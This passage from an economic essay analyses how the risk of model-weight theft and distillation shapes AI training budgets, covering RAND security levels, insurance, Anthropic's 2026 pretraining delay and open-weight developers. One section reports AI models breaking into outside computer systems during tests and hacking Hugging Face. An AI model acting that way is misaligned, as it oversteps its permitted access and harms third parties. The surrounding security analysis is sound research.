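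If a billion-dollar run would be best without copying, the company should spend $910 million in the mild case and $310 million in the severe one. If it ignores the risk and spends the full billion, it gives up about $2 million of expected profit in the mild case. In the severe case, its expected profit is $114 million instead of $310 million. The billion-dollar run still makes money on average in the severe case, but a run that would have earned only 1.5 times its cost without copying would not.

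The reductions in spending depend heavily on *b*. They are 15 and 86 per cent when *b* is 0.7, and 7 and 57 per cent when it is 0.3. When *b* is higher, larger runs keep adding to earnings, so the company gains more from the last few hundred million dollars it spends and cuts more when copying takes part of that gain. The scaling law for pretraining suggests a value towards the lower end. If equal falls in loss are always worth the same amount of money, the reductions are only 4 and 39 per cent. But a small fall in loss may bring a valuable new ability, so nobody really knows how earnings respond.

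### How AI compares with the two cases

The closest followers are usually less than a year behind the leader, so an AI model's useful life is probably closer to one year than two. Followers who catch up through their own work shorten *T*. Copying counts toward *h* only if it gives a competitor something it wouldn't otherwise have had by then.

Weight theft looks more like the mild case, if the lack of any publicly confirmed theft from a leading developer means such thefts are rare. Distillation is faster but produces a worse copy. If it takes six months on average (*h* = 2) and leaves the developer 70 per cent of its earnings over a one-year life, the best level of spending falls by 31 per cent. Nobody has measured how much revenue distillation takes from a developer, so the 70 per cent figure could easily be wrong.

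For 2022, the size of the market matters more than how severe the copying is. Without copying, a billion-dollar run for an AI model with a two-year life is the best choice if it would earn $1.1 billion a year. With severe copying, it would have to earn $2.0 billion a year. The risk of copying affects whether to spend a billion only when expected earnings are between those figures, and in 2022 nobody was earning anything like that from a language model. If a company thought a billion-dollar run would earn $200 million a year, removing the risk of severe copying would have raised its best choice from a $10 million run to one of about $33 million, still far below a billion.

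The 2022 commenter also asked about the choice between training runs and research. If both faced the same risk, the division of spending wouldn't change. If runs faced the severe risk and research only the mild one, a company that would otherwise have divided its money equally would put about three quarters into research. A gap that wide seems unlikely, because competitors can easily hire researchers.

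Three complications could make copying more damaging than it appears from these figures. First, thieves can take the weights before the developer has sold anything. Adding a 10 per cent chance of such early theft to the mild case nearly doubles the fall in spending, from 9 to 17 per cent.

Larger models may also attract more capable thieves. Suppose that in the mild case the copying rate stays at 0.2 for runs up to $500 million but jumps to 1 for anything bigger. The company should then spend $500 million, half of what it otherwise would, because it expects a profit of $849 million at that size and at most $670 million from any larger run.

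The third complication is that nobody knows the probabilities. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, wrote that he and Arrow hadn't fully understood the problem with treating uncertainty about research as a set of probabilities. Often the people involved didn't even imagine what later happened. A board that can't tell whether *h* is 0.2 or 1 might choose a smaller run out of caution, or ignore the question because it can't put a number on it.

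A company can also pay for better security instead of shrinking the run. In the severe case, halving the copying rate raises the most profitable training budget from $310 million to $510 million and adds $200 million to expected profit, so the company could spend up to $200 million to halve the rate. Security works better against theft than against distillation, which uses answers that paying customers have to see.

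### Films and software

The reply to the 2022 comment compared AI models with films and software. A film is in one respect more exposed to copying than an AI model, because a pirated film plays on any laptop. Studios keep making expensive films, so enough people evidently still pay for them.

Film studios still spend heavily despite piracy, which is decent evidence that easy copying doesn't make large investments impossible. But it hardly shows that copying has no effect on their size, because nobody can observe what studios would spend without piracy. If piracy led a studio to spend $200 million on a film instead of $220 million, the studio would still look undeterred.

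Copyright also protects studios. People can download a pirated film at home, but a cinema chain can't openly sell tickets to one in a country that enforces copyright. Copyright therefore works best against the copiers who could take the most money. AI developers have less certain protection. They can sue over stolen trade secrets, but it isn't settled whether copyright covers weights, because training software, rather than a human author, sets the numbers. Copyright doesn't protect methods, and a distilled model need not contain any part of the original file.

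None of this restrains a state, and states do occasionally attack studios. In 2014, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea leaked several Sony films, some of them before release. The attackers apparently wanted to punish Sony for a comedy about North Korea's leader. Governments have little use for stolen films, but they might have a lot of use for a model that can find weaknesses in other countries' software.

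A stolen AI model also differs from a pirated film in that a rival can use it to train a successor.

Software is the closer comparison, especially software that runs on the seller's own computers. Customers of an online accounting service never receive its code, so they can't pass it on. AI developers sell access to their closed models in the same way, which protects the model file as long as nobody breaks in. A competitor can still study what an accounting service does and write its own version, but imitating an AI model is more automatic because the answers it gives customers can be used as training data.

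Studios also benefit from releasing many films. Arrow thought that a large company with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, acts as its own insurer. A billion-dollar run would have been many times Anthropic's revenue in 2022, but only about 3 per cent of what it took in during the first nine months of 2026. But a break-in could expose several AI models at once, so their risks aren't as separate as those of films.

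### What insurance could cover

The same reply suggested that developers could insure against theft fairly cheaply. Insurance transfers a loss without reducing it, and an insurer has to charge at least the average loss to stay in business. On a billion-dollar run, copying reduces expected earnings by $92 million in the mild case and $886 million in the severe one. A developer could afford the premium in the mild case, but in the severe case it would cost almost as much as the run.

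A fair premium equals the average loss from copying, so a company that cares only about its average profit would choose the same size of run with or without insurance. Insurance would lead to larger runs mainly at companies that couldn't survive the loss if copying happened, as was probably true of Anthropic in 2022.

Ordinary cyber insurance would be little help. It typically pays for investigating a break-in, restoring data, notifying customers, defending lawsuits, and income lost while systems are down. It commonly excludes the commercial value of stolen trade secrets, which is most of what a developer would lose. The developer would have to negotiate separate cover, and the insurer would have hardly any past thefts to base a price on. After a theft, the two sides could argue for years about whether sales fell because of the stolen copy or because a competitor had built something better.

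Arrow described a more basic obstacle, now usually called moral hazard. If a fire policy pays more than a building is worth, the owner has a reason to burn it down, and even a smaller policy makes owners less careful. A developer fully insured against theft would have less reason to pay for security. Insurers can reduce this problem by covering only part of a loss, but the developer then bears the rest and still has a reason to shrink the run.

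### The fear of being overtaken

Competitors can copy a developer's AI models, but they also build their own. A developer that cuts its spending for fear of theft may lose its customers to a competitor that didn't cut back.

Arrow's paper helps explain why competition can raise spending. Suppose a monopolist makes $3 billion a year and would make $5 billion with an invention. It gains only $2 billion, because the new product replaces profits it already had. An outsider who took over the whole market with the same invention would gain the full $5 billion. A developer with no close rivals is like the monopolist, since its new model takes sales from its old one. But if a competitor is about to take the $3 billion anyway, the developer also gains the full $5 billion from the new model.

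Copying can have the same effect. If imitators have already cut the old model's profits from $3 billion to $1 billion, a new model adds $4 billion instead of $2 billion. Copies of the current model therefore encourage spending on the next one, although expecting the next one to be copied soon discourages it. A developer in this position might release new models more often and spend more in total, without making any single run larger.

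In the investment model, pressure from rivals increases *A*, because a larger run also saves sales that the developer would otherwise lose. A growing market also increases *A*. To offset the effect of copying, *A* has to rise by only 5 per cent in the mild case, but by 80 per cent in the severe case. If *A* doubles, the best run in the severe case costs $1.24 billion, more than the original $1 billion run without copying.

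Competitors' discoveries can also make a company's own research more productive. The semiconductor industry, for example, advanced rapidly in the 1950s and 1960s while companies built on each other's work. Levin and colleagues think strong legal protection might have made that impossible. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal later argued that a company needs research of its own to understand and use what others have found. When knowledge spreads easily, companies may therefore spend more on research to benefit from it.

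A race can also lead companies to spend more than is useful. Levin and colleagues note that a larger prize may simply encourage several companies to duplicate each other's work. Companies that fear being overtaken also still need the money to spend, which most developers lacked in 2022.

### Losses that fall on other people

All these calculations count only the developer's profit. For ordinary inventions, the main thing they leave out is the benefit to everyone else. Mansfield and his colleagues studied 17 industrial innovations and found a median rate of return of 56 per cent for society but 25 per cent for the companies that made them. Customers gain when imitators bring prices down. Arrow pointed out that once information exists, people get the most from it when they can use it for free, although free use leaves nobody with a reason to pay for producing it.

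That argument assumes that wider use does no harm, which isn't true of the thefts that worried Ladish and Heim. If a state uses stolen weights only in secret, the developer's share *s* is 1 and *M* doesn't change, so the developer's best spending doesn't fall, however much damage the state does.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a theft leads to $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected harm is $1 billion, equal to the expected profit on the billion-dollar run without copying. If the developer had to pay for that harm, it would have no financial reason to go ahead unless it could protect the weights better or otherwise reduce the danger.

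Lawsuits can make companies pay for only some of the harm they cause. Anthropic warns in a filing that its insurance may be insufficient if its models act harmfully, according to IBTimes Australia, which also cites a Wall Street Journal report that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. Those warnings are about liability, not the lost value of stolen weights. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so damage beyond that amount costs its shareholders nothing. It might also escape liability by arguing that the thief was responsible. A developer that considers only its shareholders will therefore spend too little on preventing the most harmful thefts, even if it has estimated its own losses correctly.

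## What developers have done about the risk

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic delayed a large training run to make the resulting model harder to steal, as it disclosed in the risk section of its prospectus on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the run was to pretrain a new "frontier" base model, meant to be among the most capable in the world, and that the company wanted stronger safeguards against theft of weights and intellectual property. The "security concerns" in some press reports were therefore about theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the length of the delay as "more than a month".

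On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). His two main reasons were the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Reports of the prospectus mention only theft, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay each reason accounts for.

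The delay is the most direct evidence that the risk of theft has affected a particular training run. Anthropic postponed the run but hasn't said that it reduced the run's size or budget. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research has continued in the meantime, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it finds its protections inadequate in January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

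Waiting sets a developer back, and the setback can be compared with that from a smaller training run. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, or about 20 per cent in six weeks. A model that arrives six weeks late is therefore about as far behind the trend as one that arrives on time with 17 per cent less compute. This reduction is slightly larger than the spending cut that the investment model gives for mild copying.

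The delay could cost as much as a large training run. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the new model would have raised sales by a tenth, a six-week delay would lose the company nearly $0.8 billion in sales, assuming a competitor makes the model obsolete on the same date either way. Anthropic can recover some of that by using the chips to serve customers while it waits. In the investment model's severe case, halving the copying rate was worth at most $200 million, but that was for an AI model that earned far less than Anthropic's next one should. The delay could therefore make commercial sense even if Anthropic ignored the harm a thief might do to other people.

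Tech Trenches is sceptical, and points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. It disclosed the delay just before its shares went on sale and again just after. Even so, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The change of date is therefore fairly credible. The stated reason is harder to check, since a company short of chips might have had other grounds for starting later.

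### Pauses with a different cause

Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped some work in 2026 because their models had broken into other organisations' computers. NDTV reports that a mistake in a testing environment left four Anthropic models connected to the internet, and that they got into outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI later decided to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

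In those cases, the developers were protecting outsiders from a model. The pretraining delay was partly meant to prevent theft of a model, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. Strict limits on what can leave a data centre make it harder for a thief to take the weights and for a model to attack anyone else, so some of the work Anthropic did during the delay may have served both purposes.

### RAND's five levels

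Most discussions of weight security use a scale that Sella Nevo and his colleagues set out in a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
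| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services in their routine work | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

AI Frontiers compares the measures at SL5 to those that protect nuclear weapons.

A developer at SL2 that spent $1 billion on a training run could expect to lose the weights to a gang that spent $1 million, a thousandth of the cost of the run. Even at SL4, a state that spent $50 million, a twentieth of the cost, might get them.

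Developers publish little about how well they protect their model weights. Google wrote in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 had "been aligned with RAND SL2", but according to AI Frontiers, outsiders cannot say exactly which level each company has reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced protections at roughly SL3, meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders but not the most capable states. In 2026, Anthropic published plans but no rating. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target date of 1 July 2027 for a broad programme to harden its systems against attempts to compromise its weights. Anthropic also writes there that it may "at some point in the future" be a target for the world's best-resourced attackers.

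Some failures have been much simpler than the ones those attackers would need. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 an employee of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 on the day the company announced it. Using a model without permission is easier than taking its weights, but neither case inspires much confidence in developers' security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a number Amodei says is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

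### Policies that require security

Several developers have tied the training or use of a model to its security. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the rules Anthropic set in 2025. Anthropic would add protection before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" make chemical or biological weapons, and would respond similarly to a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

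Google's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help with such weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs strong security before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs it during development. Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company couldn't reduce, and to guard it against theft in the meantime.

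All these rules depend on how dangerous a model is, regardless of what it cost to train, so a billion-dollar run that produced a harmless model wouldn't trigger any of them. The rules are therefore poor evidence that companies fear for their investment, though following them also protects that investment.

The rules are also largely voluntary. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page separates its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can change, from its compliance framework for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other regulations. The compliance framework covers the protection of weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but doesn't set a level of security they must reach. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint, among others, that the third version of the Responsible Scaling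 Policy dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risks. If Calvin is right, Anthropic delayed its run after dropping a commitment that might have required the delay.

### What protection costs

Spending on guards, equipment and security staff is probably the smaller part of the cost of security. Mathur reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a full-time contributor, 100 people would cost $33 million a year. Senior researchers in 2026 surely cost much more, but Anthropic spent more than $33 million on computing every day in the third quarter.

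The larger drawback of tighter security is slower research. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that restricting access to the weights keeps some employees from contributing as much. If each team sees only its own results, fewer people look at any one problem and mistakes survive longer. Researchers also dislike strict rules and may leave for a competitor with looser ones. Brundage thinks requiring security clearances for everyone wouldn't work, because too many of the people American companies depend on aren't American citizens.

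A rough calculation shows what slower research is worth. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company whose research goes 10 per cent slower will need 12 per cent more compute after a year to train the model it would otherwise have had:

3^0.1 ≈ 1.12

On a billion-dollar run, that is about $120 million. If research slows by 50 per cent, Brundage's example of a slowdown no company could accept, the extra cost is over $700 million. He says most security measures have a much smaller effect, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive.

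Companies that stop publishing their methods also lose a way to attract researchers and leave others to repeat their mistakes. Secrecy can make a company's claims harder to check, too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent nearly three months inside Anthropic in 2026 and measured how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions may have protected valuable secrets, but they left readers with less evidence to check.

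Some of the benefit of a company's security spending goes to others. AI Frontiers points out that fixing a bug in a widely used open-source library helps every developer that uses it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Anthropic is avoiding part of this problem by replacing outside software with its own, which is expensive. Mathur reports that Claude is speeding up that work. However, new in-house code can also have bugs, and fewer outsiders will see them.

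### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

Brundage uses the term "security doomer" for someone who thinks that companies can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He takes the view seriously because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government. Israel and the United States used the Stuxnet virus to sabotage Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, which Iran had gone to great lengths to protect. That operation reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and an AI model could be worth as much to a state.

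He proposes giving up on keeping most research findings secret, because they leak so easily. The weights are easier to guard because the file is so large and few people need direct access to it. Researchers and customers can send requests to a model, and sometimes train it further, without receiving the file. A developer could therefore limit which kinds of data leave the data centre and how fast, and require several people to approve any transfer of weights.

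A speed limit on outgoing data works less well the more text the model has to send out. Suppose a secure cluster serves only the company's researchers, at 10,000 tokens a second and about four bytes a token. A thief who took over that whole channel would need about 290 days to send out a one-terabyte file. If the cluster serves the public at 10 million tokens a second, the same file takes about seven hours, and the developer would have to notice that the outgoing data wasn't ordinary text. This is a good reason to guard a model most closely before release, when few people use it. AI Frontiers argues that this is also when a state that wants to take the lead would most want to steal it.

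Brundage points to nuclear weapons and to the secret keys behind secure websites as valuable things that their owners have mostly kept safe. Neither comparison is very close, because nuclear weapons sit unused, as he admits, and a key is tiny and can stay in a few special devices, while a popular model has to run in many places at once. If half of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 had served a single trillion-parameter model, at 16 chips a copy, they would have run over 35,000 copies. Brundage hopes for chips that keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs, but wrote that this technology wasn't yet ready for production-size models. He also wants governments to pay for some of the research.

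He seems right in his narrower claim that a company can make its weights much harder to steal without keeping every secret. But he wants theft to cost much more than training an equivalent model. By RAND's figures, a developer would need something like SL5 to meet that standard for a billion-dollar run, and according to AI Frontiers, SL5 is too expensive for any one company.

To justify spending on a large training run, though, a developer may not need to stop the strongest states, since a state that keeps the stolen file secret takes none of its customers. SL3 would stop many of the criminals and competitors that might take customers. A developer that cares only about profit could therefore reasonably stop well short of SL5, but this would leave everyone else exposed to the thefts that worried Ladish and Heim most.

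### Spending after the leaks

Anthropic's spending on computing kept rising as more cases of copying became known, which suggests that copying is not the main limit on spending. Weights leaked from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral between 2022 and 2024, the break-in at OpenAI became public in 2024, and Anthropic made its accusations of distillation in February 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing grew about seventeenfold between 2023 and 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was nearly four times the $2.33 billion spent in the same period of 2025, according to The Indian Express (2026).

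This rules out the idea that fear of copying kept total spending low after 2023, but the fear may still have had an effect. In the severe case of the investment model, copying cuts the best budget by 69 per cent, so the budget that grew seventeenfold might have grown more than fiftyfold without copying. A growing market can hide a cut of that size. The totals also include the computing used for experiments and for serving customers, so a company could have kept its largest training run small while its total computing bill rose sharply.

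Developers' continued spending is better evidence of how they respond to distillation than of how they respond to weight theft. They kept spending despite plenty of public evidence that competitors were training on their models' answers. No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights, so nobody has yet seen how developers would react to one.

### Developers that publish their weights

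Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and let almost anyone download its largest version, which has 405 billion parameters. Stanford University's AI Index estimates that training it cost about $170 million. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours, so that estimate implies a price of roughly $5.50 an hour. At the $2 an hour used earlier for Grok 4, the run would have cost $62 million. By either figure, it was one of the most expensive runs of its time, yet Meta shared the model so widely that theft could hardly have made it more available.

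A company will pay for a large run without expecting to keep the weights to itself, at least when it makes its money in another way. Meta sells advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models wasn't its business and that he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's closed technology. Free copies of its Llama models took no sales from Meta and may have helped it, because outside engineers improved the tools it used. In the investment model, Meta kept nearly all its earnings after copying. It also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a licence, which kept its largest rivals from using Llama freely.

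A developer that makes its money by selling access has something to lose by giving its model away, and Meta has moved closer to that position. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama models, and kept the weights closed. The decision is consistent with growing concern about copying, but Llama 4 had also done poorly, and Meta had changed its AI leadership and strategy. Meta may also have worried about misuse, because a developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them. KTVU reports that in August a Muse model broke into another company during a security test. Whatever its reasons, Meta closed its flagship model while continuing expensive AI development, so a company that wants to keep more of the profit can close its weights instead of spending less.

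China's open-weight developers seem to fit the theft explanation better. They publish their best models, and their known training runs cost far less than the largest American ones. DeepSeek reported that the final run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax and Z.ai each spent only about $30 million on a whole year's final runs.

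A shortage of chips and money explains this at least as well. China has far less computing power than the United States, and export controls make it hard for Chinese developers to buy the best chips. MiniMax and Z.ai have far smaller budgets than OpenAI, but they spend at least as large a share of their research compute on final runs. That share should be lower if publishing their weights discouraged large runs. They also benefit from publishing, since foreign customers who wouldn't send data to a Chinese company can run the model on their own computers.

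The French developer Mistral publishes the weights of some models, such as Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, and keeps others private, such as Mistral Medium 3 earlier that year. It trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If the run took 90 days, it used about 6.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $15 million at $2.25 an hour. Mistral sells custom models and support to companies and governments, which may pay for those services even when the weights are free. Its budget is also a fraction of OpenAI's, so the size of its runs is weak evidence of how the risk of copying affects spending.

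Switzerland's Apertus is a clearer example, because the universities and the national computing centre that trained it have no sales to protect. They published the weights, training data and methods in September 2025. By the 6*ND* rule, training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $16 million at the price used earlier for a billion-dollar run. Fear of theft can't have limited spending on that run, though a public research budget and a shared supercomputer could have.
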